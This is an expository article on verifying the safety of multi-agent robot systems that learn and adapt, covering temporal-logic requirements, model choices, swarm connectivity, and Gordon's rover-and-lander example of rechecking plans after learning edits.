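# Verifying the safety of multi-agent systems that learn and adapt, with formal and physics-based models

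## Agents that change while they run, and what a safety proof covers

Verifying a multi-agent system means proving that a group of robots or programs will meet a stated requirement, most often one about safety. Engineers usually do this before deployment. They describe the group mathematically, state the requirement just as precisely, and show that the description implies the requirement. This works best for machines that stay as their designers described them, but many robots learn new routes, retune their own controllers, wear out, and share the floor with newcomers. After such a change, the running system may no longer match the description in the proof.

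Even a small warehouse can show the difficulty. Two delivery robots, A and B, drive the same loop of four stops: depot, aisle, shelf and back corridor. The aisle has room for only one robot, and every other stop has room for both. Each robot moves one stop per minute, and B starts at the shelf when A is at the depot, half a lap behind. With four stops for each robot, there are sixteen possible pairs of positions. Only four of these pairs ever occur from this start, and none of them puts both robots in the aisle, so listing the four pairs proves that the robots never meet there.

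Then A learns a shortcut from the shelf straight to the depot, which cuts its lap to three minutes while B's still takes four. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, the robots run through all twelve combinations of A's three stops and B's four, including the one that puts both in the aisle. If A uses the shortcut from its first lap, they meet seven minutes after the start. The old argument was valid, but it assumed that A's lap takes four minutes, so it no longer applies.

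### States, runs and properties

An *agent* is a robot or program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A *team*, such as A and B, is a small group of agents that may have different roles and plans. A *swarm* is a large group of agents that follow the same simple local rules without a central controller. *Adaptation* is any change to an agent's plan, controller or parameters during operation, whether the change was learned or programmed.

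A *state* of the warehouse is a pair of robot positions, and a *run* is the sequence of states the robots pass through. Delivery work has no natural end, so verifiers usually treat runs as infinitely long. The *model* is the mathematical description of the agents and their surroundings that a proof is about. Here it consists of the loop, the rule of one stop per minute, and the starting positions. It leaves out batteries, wheels and people, and the proof applies to the real warehouse only if those omissions are harmless.

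A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as two robots standing in the aisle at once. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every parcel reaching the shelf. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) made this distinction exact for properties that a Büchi automaton (a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs) can express. They also showed that each such property is equivalent to a safety property and a liveness property combined.

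A run violates a safety property at a definite step, after which no continuation can repair it. By contrast, *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies *P*. Somebody watching the warehouse can therefore see two robots meet in the aisle when it happens, but can never be certain from a finite observation that a late parcel will not arrive. Safety alone is not enough. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, two robots switched off in the depot will never meet in the aisle, but they will not deliver any parcels.

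### Proof, testing and validation

A proof, such as the earlier list of the four pairs of positions, covers every run of the model. For plans as simple as those of A and B, a computer can find a proof by *model checking*, an automatic search through all reachable states of the model for a violation. Testing means running the real robots, or a simulation of them, on some cases, for example by watching the robots for a day. A test on real robots includes the effects of real wheels and floors, but it covers only the runs that somebody tried. In validation, engineers compare the model with the real system to find out whether a proof about the model applies to the system. For example, timing A's laps with a stopwatch would have revealed the shortcut on the first lap.

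In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judged testing and simulation insufficient on their own to establish that autonomous robots behave correctly. They work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software, so they may be inclined to this view, but a simple calculation supports it. Ten robots on a four-stop loop have 4¹⁰ combinations of positions, slightly over a million, and a bad one may turn up only after a rare sequence of events.

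In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that nobody can ever have a precise model of the real world, so they propose a different method for each part of a system: formal proof for an agent's high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control that carries them out, and trials in real environments for the hardware. The proof would show only that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Two agents could both meet that standard and still collide in an aisle that each believed to be empty.

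A case from space robotics shows why hardware trials matter. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a vehicle with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper, designed to catch orbital debris without colliding with it. The team wrote twenty requirements and checked the system by proof before operation and by monitoring during operation, in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected the faults the team deliberately injected. The experiments also revealed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

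A proof shows only that the property holds if the model and its assumptions hold. When a change makes the model or an assumption false, the proof is void for the changed system, though the system may be safe. If A had learned to wait one minute at the depot as well as to take the shortcut, the old proof would have been void, but A's lap would still have lasted four minutes and the robots would have stayed apart. Losing a proof removes a reason to believe that the system is safe, and somebody has to do further work to find out whether it still is.

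### Changes that void a proof

Five kinds of change can break the "if" part. Each of them attacks a different assumption.

| Change | In the warehouse | What the proof had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| An edit to a plan | A goes from the shelf straight to the depot | A's lap has four stops |
| A shift in controller parameters | A's speed controller, still learning, takes the aisle more slowly | Every move lasts one minute |
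| A change in a robot's physics | A worn brake or a heavier load makes A overshoot its stop | A robot stops where the model has it stop |
| Agents joining or leaving | A third robot enters the depot beside A | The group has two members |
| A change in the surroundings | Somebody leaves a pallet in the back corridor | The corridor is clear |

How to respond to a change depends a good deal on whether there is any signal that it has happened. The system's own software makes the edits to a plan, so it can record them. Diana Gordon, who pioneered the study of safe adaptive agents and later published as Diana Spears, gave an example in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One line of an agent's plan sends it from location 3 to location 4 if the path is clear, the ground is fairly level and the schedule permits. Learning changes the 4 to a 6.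 Because the software made this edit, it can trigger a *reverification*, a fresh check of the property after the change, and give the checker the edit's location.

Updates to a learned controller also leave a record, but a less useful one, because a small shift in many parameters doesn't clearly correspond to any part of a plan. Some researchers therefore do the checking during training. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) groups techniques that aim to keep an agent within its specification while it learns. The older practice was to verify the policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) only once it was finished.

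A brake can wear or a pallet can appear without any warning to the system. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists slipping objects, people walking into the work area and failed sensors as events that checks during training and planning cannot anticipate. Mismatches between the model and the world then have to be detected while the system runs, early enough for an intervention to help. A more ambitious idea is to keep recomputing the numbers in the proof. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) suggests that a fast enough solver could update a car's safety boundary using the current friction and road geometry instead of values fixed in advance. The paper lists this as an application its method would make possible, so it is more a prospect than a result.

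Robots can also join or leave while the system runs. A new robot can register with the others, but one that loses power in the aisle may disappear without sending a message. Both events change the size of the model. Adding a third robot to the loop increases the number of conceivable states from sixteen to sixty-four, and the old proof does not cover the third robot.

### Why one agent's change concerns the whole group

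The shortcut replaced a trip along the back corridor, and A still stood in the aisle for one minute per lap. B had not changed, and a check of A's plan alone would have found no problem. But "never both in the aisle" is a property of pairs of positions, and the pairs that occur depend on the relative timing of the two plans. A change anywhere in one plan can therefore alter which pairs are reachable.

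In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon drew the plans of two planetary rovers and a lander. Each plan had only two or three states, yet she remarked that most readers would probably be unable to tell by inspection whether the three together satisfied two simple requirements. An automatic checker can tell, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gordon also noted that the methods then available for verifying software that changes did not cover a group in which one member's adaptation alters the behaviour of the whole.

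Gordon's most striking example comes from outside robotics. In 1991 New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, so the telephone company AT&T put its own generators on the local grid to help. By Gordon's account, which draws on the *New York Times*, this overloaded the local supply and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network failed, the failure spread to communications across the country and to air traffic control, and air travel stopped nationwide. People rather than software made the change, and there was no safety proof for it to invalidate, but the case is still a very good example of a sensible local adjustment with consequences far beyond what the people making it could see.

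### Origins of the field

The idea of giving software agents provable limits is older than the work on agents that learn. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that there should be a credible and computationally tractable way to make autonomous agents obey Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law before anyone releases them into the world. That law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. One of their examples is a program that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

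Weld and Etzioni proposed a constraint called *dont-disturb*, which requires that if a condition *C* holds before the agent starts, it still holds after every action in the agent's plan. A planner tests each action against the constraints before adding it. If an action could violate one, the planner must find a way to prevent the violation or leave the action out, even when that means refusing a human order. The guarantee assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that every action has fully predictable effects, and that the agent is the sole cause of change. The last assumption is false when two robots work in the same warehouse. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and offered the scheme to illustrate the technical problems, without claiming it was the right way to build agents.

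Gordon addressed the safety of agents that learn, starting with *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998). She replaced Asimov's law, which is too general to check, with requirements that a program can test, such as never deleting a user's file. She wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and quick, since a robot in the field cannot stop for hours while a checker goes through its entire plan. Her 2000 paper identified some changes to a plan that always preserve certain kinds of proved property, and gave faster ways to recheck the plan after other changes.

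By then she had also started a second line of research with William Spears, her colleague at the Naval Research Laboratory. In *Distributed Spatial Control and Global Monitoring of Mobile Agents*, Gordon, Spears and colleagues (1999) control a swarm by artificial physics, in which each agent moves as if its neighbours exerted forces on it. The formation can recover from minor disturbances without a central plan. They warn that these local rules might fail under corrupted control software, severe environmental conditions or widespread mechanical failure, so they add a global observer that collects alerts from the agents and intervenes if the alerts are too frequent for too long.

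In the interview with Muehlhauser, Gordon names three main offshoots of her work that she knows of. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center built on it for aircraft and spacecraft. They replaced her logical properties with ones from control theory, such as stability, and compared a system's inputs and outputs with a reference model during operation. At the research institute SRI International, John Rushby began with model checking and later proposed using a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers would derive an online performance monitor from the safety case. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California applied safety constraints to teams in which people and software agents share decisions.

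The first two offshoots moved from proof before deployment to checks during operation, and Gordon says she did the same, because logic-based methods were hard to scale to complex real problems. The 2026 survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes a continuing struggle to balance the strength of a guarantee against the complexity of the systems it can cover. Farrell and colleagues say that assuring autonomous systems is still an unsolved problem, and that robot groups that adapt or reconfigure themselves are one source of the difficulty.

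### The order of the work

To guarantee the safety of a group of agents that adapts, engineers first have to define the requirement and the model, because the proof depends on both. Exhaustive search can then verify the plans of a small team, but large swarms and robots in continuous motion require other mathematical methods. Engineers also have to limit what the agents can learn, or recheck the system after each change. To handle unannounced changes, the running system needs a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that can take over. Trials on real robots show whether the model was accurate enough for these safeguards to be relied on, and they supply part of the evidence for the safety case.

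## Stating the safety requirement and choosing a model

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a robot parked across a fire exit. People describe hazards in ordinary language, but a checker needs a statement that is either true or false for each run of a model. Writing that statement means settling details that ordinary language leaves open, such as what distance counts as too close, and for which robots.

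### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers often begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2006) applied this method to a swarm of robots that keep in radio contact with their neighbours, avoid obstacles and travel as a group towards a beacon. They considered failures of a robot's motors, radio, avoidance sensors, beacon sensor and control system, as well as the failure of all of these at once.

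The complete failure of a robot turned out to be one of the milder cases. The robot sends no messages, so its neighbours stop counting it as a member and the swarm steers round it as an obstacle. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works can do more harm. Its neighbours still receive its messages and try to stay in contact with it, so it can anchor the whole swarm and hold it back from the beacon.

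A requirement like "the swarm tolerates the loss of three robots" is therefore incomplete until it specifies how the robots are lost. The robots in an anchored swarm also keep their distances and stay connected, so only a requirement about reaching the beacon would expose the problem. A model can include partial failure by giving each robot a health state. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) derives such states from a hazard assessment and uses them to trace how component faults affect the way the swarm reorganises.

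Some hazards come from *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings and is hard to predict from any one controller. *AERoS* (2023), a process for assuring such behaviour, traces how one robot's failure affects its neighbours and creates a hazard for the swarm, then states a requirement for the whole swarm.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, took requirements from this process for five robots that move carriers of coats and bags in a public cloakroom. To keep the fire exit clear, they marked out a red zone of 85 by 185 cm that no robot may enter. At most one robot at a time may enter the 50 cm amber margin around it. They also required that fewer than 10% of the robots be stationary, meaning unmoved for over ten seconds, outside the delivery area at any time.

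Even a precise percentage limit can become a different requirement when robots join or leave the swarm. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20%, so the rule allows none, while a swarm of fifty may have four.

### Two requirements in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The sign □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". The other signs are the usual ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ⇒ for "implies", ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is".

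Take the rule that the two warehouse robots must never drive into the aisle in the same minute, which forbids a joint action:

□ ¬(enter_A ∧ enter_B)

Here enter_A is true in any minute when A drives into the aisle, and enter_B is defined the same way for B. One of Gordon's requirements for her rovers and lander has this form. In the warehouse, the rule keeps the robots from being in the aisle together only because each one leaves after a minute. If A learns to wait there, B can drive in behind it without breaking the rule. Requiring that the two robots are never in the aisle at the same time, □ ¬(in_A ∧ in_B), rules out that case too.

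A minimum distance *d* between any two robots looks like this, where p_i is the position of robot *i* and the bars stand for distance:

□ ∀i ∀j (i ≠ j ⇒ ‖p_i − p_j‖ ≥ d)

The formula applies only at the moments the model records, so the robots could violate the requirement between them. Suppose the model records positions once a second, and each robot can drive at 2 m/s, the top speed listed for the cloakroom robots. Two robots that are two metres apart at two consecutive readings could have swapped places in between by driving through the same spot. To guarantee that they always stay at least one metre apart, they would have to be at least three metres apart at every reading. Barrier functions avoid this problem by limiting how fast the distance may shrink at every instant.

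### What "connected" means

The third requirement, that a swarm stays connected, is much harder to write down. In *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues (2005) tried to do so for a swarm that runs the alpha algorithm. According to their university's record of the paper, they believed this was the first use of a formal logic to specify a robot swarm's properties.

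Under the alpha algorithm, robots do not need to know their own positions. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts its presence, and the robots close enough to receive the broadcast are its neighbours. If the number of neighbours falls below a threshold α, the robot turns round. Once it has regained contact, it turns in a random direction, which keeps the swarm from clumping together.

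The specification simplifies this. Robots move on a grid in four directions, α is 1, and there is no collision avoidance. Each robot is in either a forward mode or a coherence mode, and four rules govern what it does:

- In forward mode and connected, it drives forward.
- In forward mode and not connected, it turns round and switches to coherence mode.
- In coherence mode and not connected, it keeps driving forward.
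- In coherence mode and connected, it turns left or right and switches to forward mode.

A variable π_i is true when robot *i* takes a step. One part of the robot's specification limits what can happen to it:

Safety_i = (π_i ∧ CompAction_i) ∨ (¬π_i ∧ idle_i)

In words, robot *i* either makes one of its permitted moves or, if another robot is acting, stays as it is. A part named Liveness_i contains the four rules. The swarm's specification joins the specifications of all the robots with "and", and adds that only one robot acts at a time. It does not fix the order in which they act, so it covers every possible one.

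The four rules are safety properties by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a robot that breaks one does so at a specific step. The formulas don't require robot 2 ever to take a turn. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) adds that requirement in one version of its model, where every robot must move infinitely often.

The emergent properties come next. Robot *i* is connected if some other robot is within radio range r_w:

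connected_i = ∃j (j ≠ i ∧ ‖p_i − p_j‖ < r_w)

- Property 1: □◇ ∀i connected_i. However late it is in the run, there will be another moment at which every robot has a neighbour.
- Property 2: ◇□ (every robot has at least *k* neighbours). From some moment on, this holds permanently.

The goal is then to prove that the swarm's specification implies each property. Winfield and colleagues reported that an automatic theorem prover could complete such proofs, though slowly, after they restricted the model to a finite grid and a finite number of robots. Neither property requires the swarm to be connected at every moment. This algorithm could not meet that requirement, since a robot turns back only after it has lost contact.

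Both properties also allow the swarm to split. Four robots in two pairs at opposite ends of a building satisfy property 1 forever. Ten robots in two separate groups of five satisfy property 2 with *k* = 4. Raising *k* to 5 rules out any split of ten robots, because one group would have at most five members, each with at most four neighbours. But it also forces the robots to crowd together, and if two more robots join, two groups of six satisfy property 2 again.

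A more direct definition is that, however one divides the swarm into two groups, some robot in one group is within range of some robot in the other. A computer that has all the positions can check this quickly by starting from one robot, moving to its neighbours and then to theirs, and seeing whether it reaches every robot. The robots themselves would have to pass messages to find out. The definition still allows shapes that few people would call "together". With a range of two metres, forty robots could form a chain almost 78 metres long, and one failure in the middle would cut it in two.

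The order of the symbols matters too. Dixon and colleagues checked □◇ connected_i for each robot separately, which is weaker than property 1. If one robot shuttles between two others that are far apart, each of the three has a neighbour again and again, but the three never all have one at the same time. Even the weaker requirement failed in their three-robot models. In one run, a robot loses contact with the other two, turns round, and then follows them forever at the same speed, so it never regains contact.

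### Every robot, the average and the odds

The strongest kind of guarantee covers every robot in every run, such as "no robot ever enters the red zone." Abeywickrama and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to check whether this property held. PRISM found a violation and produced an example run in which a robot enters the zone at timestep 11. They also used PRISM to calculate the probability that a robot enters within a given time, which is more useful when violations are tolerable but should be rare. Their model used data from simulations, so the results depend on how well those simulations represent real robots.

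Weaker guarantees concern the group on average. The same paper gives equations for the average number of robots searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding an obstacle. Let P_a be the probability that a searching robot has to avoid something in one timestep, and P_s the probability that it finds a carrier. Leaving out robots that return from other tasks, the number searching changes as follows:

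N_search(t + 1) = (1 − P_a)(1 − P_s) N_search(t)

With 100 robots searching, P_a = 0.1 and P_s = 0.05 (made-up values), the equation gives 85.5 robots still searching one step later. This figure is an average over many runs, so it need not be a whole number.

A guarantee that robots keep a safe distance on average does not rule out a collision. Suppose ten robots, each 25 cm wide, must keep their centres at least one metre apart. Eight have their nearest neighbour three metres away, and the other two are touching, with their centres 25 cm apart. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is (8 × 3 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 2.45 metres, more than twice the limit.

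The average number of violations is more useful than other averages because it limits the probability of a violation. If the expected number of robots in the red zone at a given moment is 0.01, then by Markov's inequality the probability that the zone contains at least one robot is at most 1%. This limit applies to each moment separately, so the probability that a robot enters the zone at some point during a whole evening can still be close to 100%.

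The drone framework sets a target failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous operations, and uses a Markov model (a model of random transitions between states) to calculate what fraction of faults the safety monitor must catch. A stated probability needs a unit, because whether it is low enough depends on what it counts. For example, if the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 per robot per hour, fifty robots working for a thousand hours would have about a 39% chance of at least one failure. That figure assumes independent failures, but a faulty software update could affect all fifty robots at once.

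### Choosing a model

No single kind of model suits all these requirements. The table compares five.

| Model | What engineers can prove with it | What they must know in advance | How it scales | Changes it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata (states and transitions) | Any temporal-logic requirement on those states, for every run | Each agent's plan, the number of agents and the timing of their steps | Exponential growth with the number of agents | Plan edits already shown to preserve the property; other edits need a recheck |
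| Hybrid models (discrete modes with continuous motion) | Limits on continuous quantities, such as distance, across changes of mode | The equations of motion in each mode and the conditions for switching | Usually only a few agents | Parameter changes within the range the proof allowed for |
| Probabilistic macroscopic models | Average numbers and probabilities for the group | How often robots switch between tasks | Well, because the model only counts the robots in each task | One robot replacing another, if the rates stay the same |
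| Particle models | Group quantities such as density and average speed, usually as averages | The forces between robots and how closely the robots follow them | Very well; averages become steadier as numbers grow | Small disturbances and modest changes in numbers, but not new force rules |
| Barrier functions | That the system never leaves a safe set, for example that every pair keeps its distance | A motion model, the limits of braking and steering, and the neighbours' positions | One condition per pair, so 45 for ten robots, or fewer if only nearby pairs count | Any change to a plan or learned controller if a safety filter corrects its commands, but not weaker brakes |

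A model that tracks each robot separately grows much faster with the number of robots than one that only counts the robots in each state. In Dixon and colleagues' model, a robot on an 8 × 8 grid has 64 positions, four directions and two modes, which makes 512 states. Two robots have 262,144 combinations, and three have about 134 million. The cloakroom robots have six states each, so fifty of them would have about 8 × 10³⁸ combinations if we track each one, but only about 3.5 million if we count the robots in each state. However, we cannot tell from the counts which two robots are about to collide.

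Hybrid models come closest to real motion, but engineers have mostly applied them to small systems. Luckcuck and colleagues' examples include proofs for surgical robots and for the navigation of a ground vehicle. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning Emergent Behaviors in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2015) connects robots' continuous motion and control programs to a property of the whole swarm, and demonstrates this on a simple scenario in which robots reach consensus. For particle models, kinetic theory supplies equations for deriving group averages from many individual movements.

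Even after choosing a kind of model, decisions about how the robots move in it can reverse the verification result. For two robots under the alpha algorithm, Dixon and colleagues found that the connection requirement held if both moved at the same time but failed if they took turns or moved at independent rates. They had expected independent rates to be the most realistic, since real robots share no clock, but that model let one robot take hundreds of steps before the other moved. They chose simultaneous movement because the real robots check their radio contact several times per step, so they react to a loss at nearly the same moment. An update that made those checks less frequent would undermine this reasoning, even if it changed none of the four rules.

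A warehouse could well use several of these models together: an automaton for the aisle rule, a barrier function for the minimum distance, and a macroscopic model to predict congestion.

### How a specification can fail

A proof covers only the hazards that someone wrote down. If the engineers of the beacon swarm had listed only "working" and "dead" as robot conditions, they would have missed the anchor. Many hazards also lie outside the software. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) cites a count of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90% of them, and software bugs caused no more than 3%. The figures are old, and 28 of the 30 or so deaths from bugs came from a single failed missile interception, so I wouldn't rely on the exact shares. Still, a hazard list limited to the program code would have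 missed the causes of nearly all these deaths.

A specification can also hold only because the agents do nothing useful, as with the two robots switched off in the depot. Even "every order leads to a delivery" is true if no orders arrive. The cloakroom's limit on stationary robots rules out a swarm that stops, but a robot that keeps dodging its neighbours doesn't count as stationary, though it may never deliver a coat. In the simpler of the two simulations, robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were doing their work. One way to check that useful work is possible is to have the model checker find a witness, an example run that reaches a stated goal such as a completed delivery. Requiring success in every run takes a liveness property.

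Liveness properties are easy to get wrong too. Winikoff points out that "the robot eventually cleans the area" is too weak, because "eventually" sets no deadline. It is also too strong, because a blocked path can make success impossible. He therefore considers requiring success only where it is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) ⇒ [P]G

Here I stands for the assumptions about the starting state, G for the goal, A for a sequence of available actions and P for the robot's program. [A]G means that G must hold after A. So if some sequence of actions would reach the goal, the program must reach it. Even this requirement is too strong. Winikoff gives the example of a prize behind one of two doors, where the agent can open only one. Opening the right door would win the prize, but the agent has no way of knowing which door that is.

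Finally, a limit may suit only the hardware it was chosen for. Winikoff's example is binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. Programmers had relied on published proofs of it for years when Joshua Bloch learned of a bug in his version in the Java library. The program found the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum, and on a very long list the sum exceeded the largest number the program could represent. The proofs assumed this would never happen, which was reasonable when computers had too little memory for such a list.

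A robot's minimum distance can go out of date in the same way. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs half a metre to stop from 2 m/s, so a one-metre limit leaves half a metre to spare when the obstacle is stationary. If new motors raise its speed to 3 m/s, it needs 1.125 metres, and the one-metre limit is too short. Writing the limit as v²/2b plus a margin, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, shows how it depends on both and lets software recompute it when either changes. The margin also has to cover delays, since a robot at 2 m/s travels a metre if a warning arrives half a second late. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) found in field experiments with a collision checker that unreliable networks and broadcast delays limited swarm size more than computing time did.

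## Proving a team's plan safe and rechecking it after learning

A computer can check a small team's plans by going through every joint state, but repeating the check fast enough each time an agent learns something is harder. Gordon studied this problem with her two planetary rovers and a lander. The far rover, F, collects samples and hands them to the intermediary rover, I, which takes them to the lander, L. The lander also transmits data to Earth. These plans are much simpler than real ones, but we can follow them by hand, and their errors are easy to miss.

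### Three plans and one joint plan

Each plan is a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. At every time step, each agent chooses an action that its current state permits, observes the other agents' actions, and moves to its next state. A state's name describes a subtask and does not always determine the action. L, for instance, may pause in its transmitting state. Gordon does not specify how an agent chooses among its permitted actions, so a proof has to cover every choice.

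| Agent and state | Permitted actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| F, collecting | collect, deliver | Stays if F collects while I delivers; otherwise delivering |
| F, delivering | deliver | Collecting if I delivers; otherwise stays |
| I, receiving | receive | Delivering if F delivers while L transmits; otherwise stays |
| I, delivering | deliver | Stays if L transmits; otherwise receiving |
| L, transmitting | transmit, pause | Stays if I delivers; if I receives, goes to receiving after transmitting and to pausing after a pause |
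| L, receiving | receive | Transmitting if I receives; otherwise stays |
| L, pausing | pause | Receiving if I receives; transmitting if I delivers |

F starts in its collecting state and I in its receiving state, while L may start in any of its three.

Each agent's next state depends on what the others do, so the checker combines the plans into a joint plan. The joint plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states and, by coincidence, 12 joint actions. It contains a transition only where all three plans allow one under the same joint action. For example, suppose F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting. If F delivers, I receives and L transmits, then F and I move to their delivering states and L moves to its receiving state.

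### Checking both requirements

The safety requirement is that I never delivers while L transmits, because L would then have to receive new data while sending older data to Earth. The liveness requirement is that after F delivers, L eventually receives.

□ ¬(I_deliver ∧ L_transmit)

□ (F_deliver ⇒ ◇ L_receive)

Gordon calls a ban on a joint action an *invariance property*. A *response property* requires that whenever one action (the trigger) occurs, another (the response) eventually follows.

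To test the safety requirement, the model checker follows every permitted joint action from the three possible starting states and reaches seven of the twelve joint states. Agent I is in its delivering state in only one of those seven, and there L is in its receiving state and cannot transmit, so the requirement holds.

The liveness requirement needs a different search, since only an infinite run can violate it. The plan has finitely many states, so if L can go forever without receiving after F delivers, the plan must contain a loop in which this happens. To find such loops, the checker runs a small extra automaton alongside the joint plan. This automaton enters a "bad" state when F has delivered and L has not yet received. Whenever the search reaches a bad state, a second search starts there and looks for a path back to it. Such a path would be a loop in which L never receives what F delivered.

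The rovers' joint plan has no such loop. In every reachable joint state where L is transmitting or pausing, I is receiving, so L reaches its own receiving state within two steps.

### Edits that need no recheck

A *learning operator* is a defined kind of change that learning may make to a plan. Gordon's operators change the transitions between existing states, or the actions that cause those transitions:

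- Delete removes a transition.
- Specialise keeps a transition but removes some of the actions that cause it.
- Add creates a transition between two states that had none.
- Generalise lets further actions cause an existing transition.
- Move takes actions away from one transition and gives them to another that starts in the same state.

Deleting and specialising can only remove runs, so every run of the new plan was already a run of the old plan. If all the old runs met a requirement, the new ones do too. Gordon proves this for any property that must hold in every run, including liveness properties. For example, deleting a transition between F's delivery and L's receipt removes every run that used that transition, rather than cutting those runs short, so it can't create a run in which F delivers and L then waits forever.

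Adding or generalising transitions can create new runs, so neither is guaranteed to preserve safety. For example, a single new transition that lets I deliver while L transmits would violate the safety requirement.

Moving actions from one transition to another only sometimes preserves verified properties. If the team has one shared joint plan, and learning moves actions to a transition that already existed or to one that leads back to the same state, no new state becomes reachable. The moved actions were also already available in the states where they now apply. A forbidden action that was unreachable therefore remains unreachable, and invariance properties still hold.

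Response properties may no longer hold after the move, because it can create a loop. For example, in the joint state where F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting, the plan could be changed so that the whole team stays in that state when F delivers, I receives and L transmits. The three agents can then repeat these actions forever. Agent I never delivers in this loop, so the safety requirement holds, but F keeps delivering and L never receives.

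| Edit | Invariance, one shared plan | Response, one shared plan | Either property, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or specialise | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Add or generalise | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |
| Move to an existing transition or back to the same state | Preserved | Recheck | Recheck |
| Move to a new transition to another state | Recheck | Recheck | Recheck |

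The warehouse robot's shortcut belongs in the bottom row.

### Why separate plans lose a guarantee

If the agents share one plan, the agent with the most computing power edits it, checks it, and sends everyone a copy. If they keep separate plans, each agent edits its own, and an edit that looks harmless in one plan can affect the joint plan differently.

In Gordon's example, L's plan changes so that L stays in its transmitting state instead of moving to its receiving state. This makes no new state reachable in L's own plan. But suppose again that F is collecting, I is receiving and L is transmitting, and that F delivers, I receives and L transmits. Agents F and I move to their delivering states as before, while L stays in its transmitting state. In this new joint state, I can deliver while L transmits, which breaks the safety requirement.

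In the shared plan all three agents stayed put, but here only L does. Generalising has a similar problem. The joint plan has a transition only where the agents' conditions overlap, so widening one agent's condition can create a new overlap and therefore a new joint transition.

Deleting and specialising remain safe even when every agent edits its own plan, because removing an option from one agent can only remove joint runs. Nobody has to rebuild the joint plan after these edits, which makes them especially useful for a large team.

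### When the properties hold but the work stops

Gordon's example of a safe deletion is a damaged transmitter. L deletes its transmit action, and by her theorem both requirements still hold, so no recheck is needed. The requirements do hold, but tracing the plans shows that the team stops working.

I moves to its delivering state only when F delivers while L transmits. L never transmits again, so apart from a delivery already under way, I never delivers again. F gets stuck in its delivering state because it leaves that state only when I delivers. L keeps cycling through its three states and performs its receive action every third step, although there is nothing to receive.

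The liveness requirement survives because it mentions only L's receive action, and L performs that action regularly whether or not a sample arrives. A better requirement would be:

□ (F_deliver ⇒ ◇ (I_deliver ∧ L_receive))

The original plans don't satisfy this property, because L can pause every time it could transmit, and then agent I never delivers. Deletion preserves whatever is true of every run, but it can remove all the runs that succeed. Here, some runs got samples to the lander before the deletion, and none do afterwards.

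A more extreme deletion makes every requirement true. If L deletes all the transitions out of its receiving state, the team has no infinite runs left, because L always reaches that state and then has no next move. With no runs to violate them, "L eventually receives" and "L never receives" both hold. Gordon says the learner must check that at least one infinite run remains. The plan with the broken transmitter would pass that check, since the agents can go on forever without delivering anything.

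One remedy is to have the model checker search again for a witness, such as a run in which I delivers while L receives. Even a "safe" deletion therefore requires some rechecking if the team is supposed to remain useful.

### Rechecking only what changed

For the other edits, Gordon gives *incremental* algorithms, which reuse the results of the previous check. The algorithm for general edits stores the joint plan as a table with a row for each joint state and a column for each joint action. The rovers' table has 12 × 12 = 144 entries.

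Take the edit that makes L stay in its transmitting state, and apply it only to the case where F delivers, I receives and L transmits. The recheck then goes as follows:

1. Update the entries that involve the edit. L's transmitting state occurs in four joint states and the edit concerns one joint action, so this means four entries.
2. Keep only those joint states that the previous check reached. There are two, with I receiving in both and F either collecting or delivering.
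3. From these two, follow only the edited action. Both lead to the joint state in which F and I are delivering and L is transmitting.
4. Search onwards from there as usual. In this joint state I can deliver while L transmits, so the algorithm reports a violation after examining one new state.

When checking invariance properties, the search can also skip any state that the previous check already covered. This doesn't work for response properties because they depend on the order of events, so a state that was harmless after one history may complete a loop that violates the property after another.

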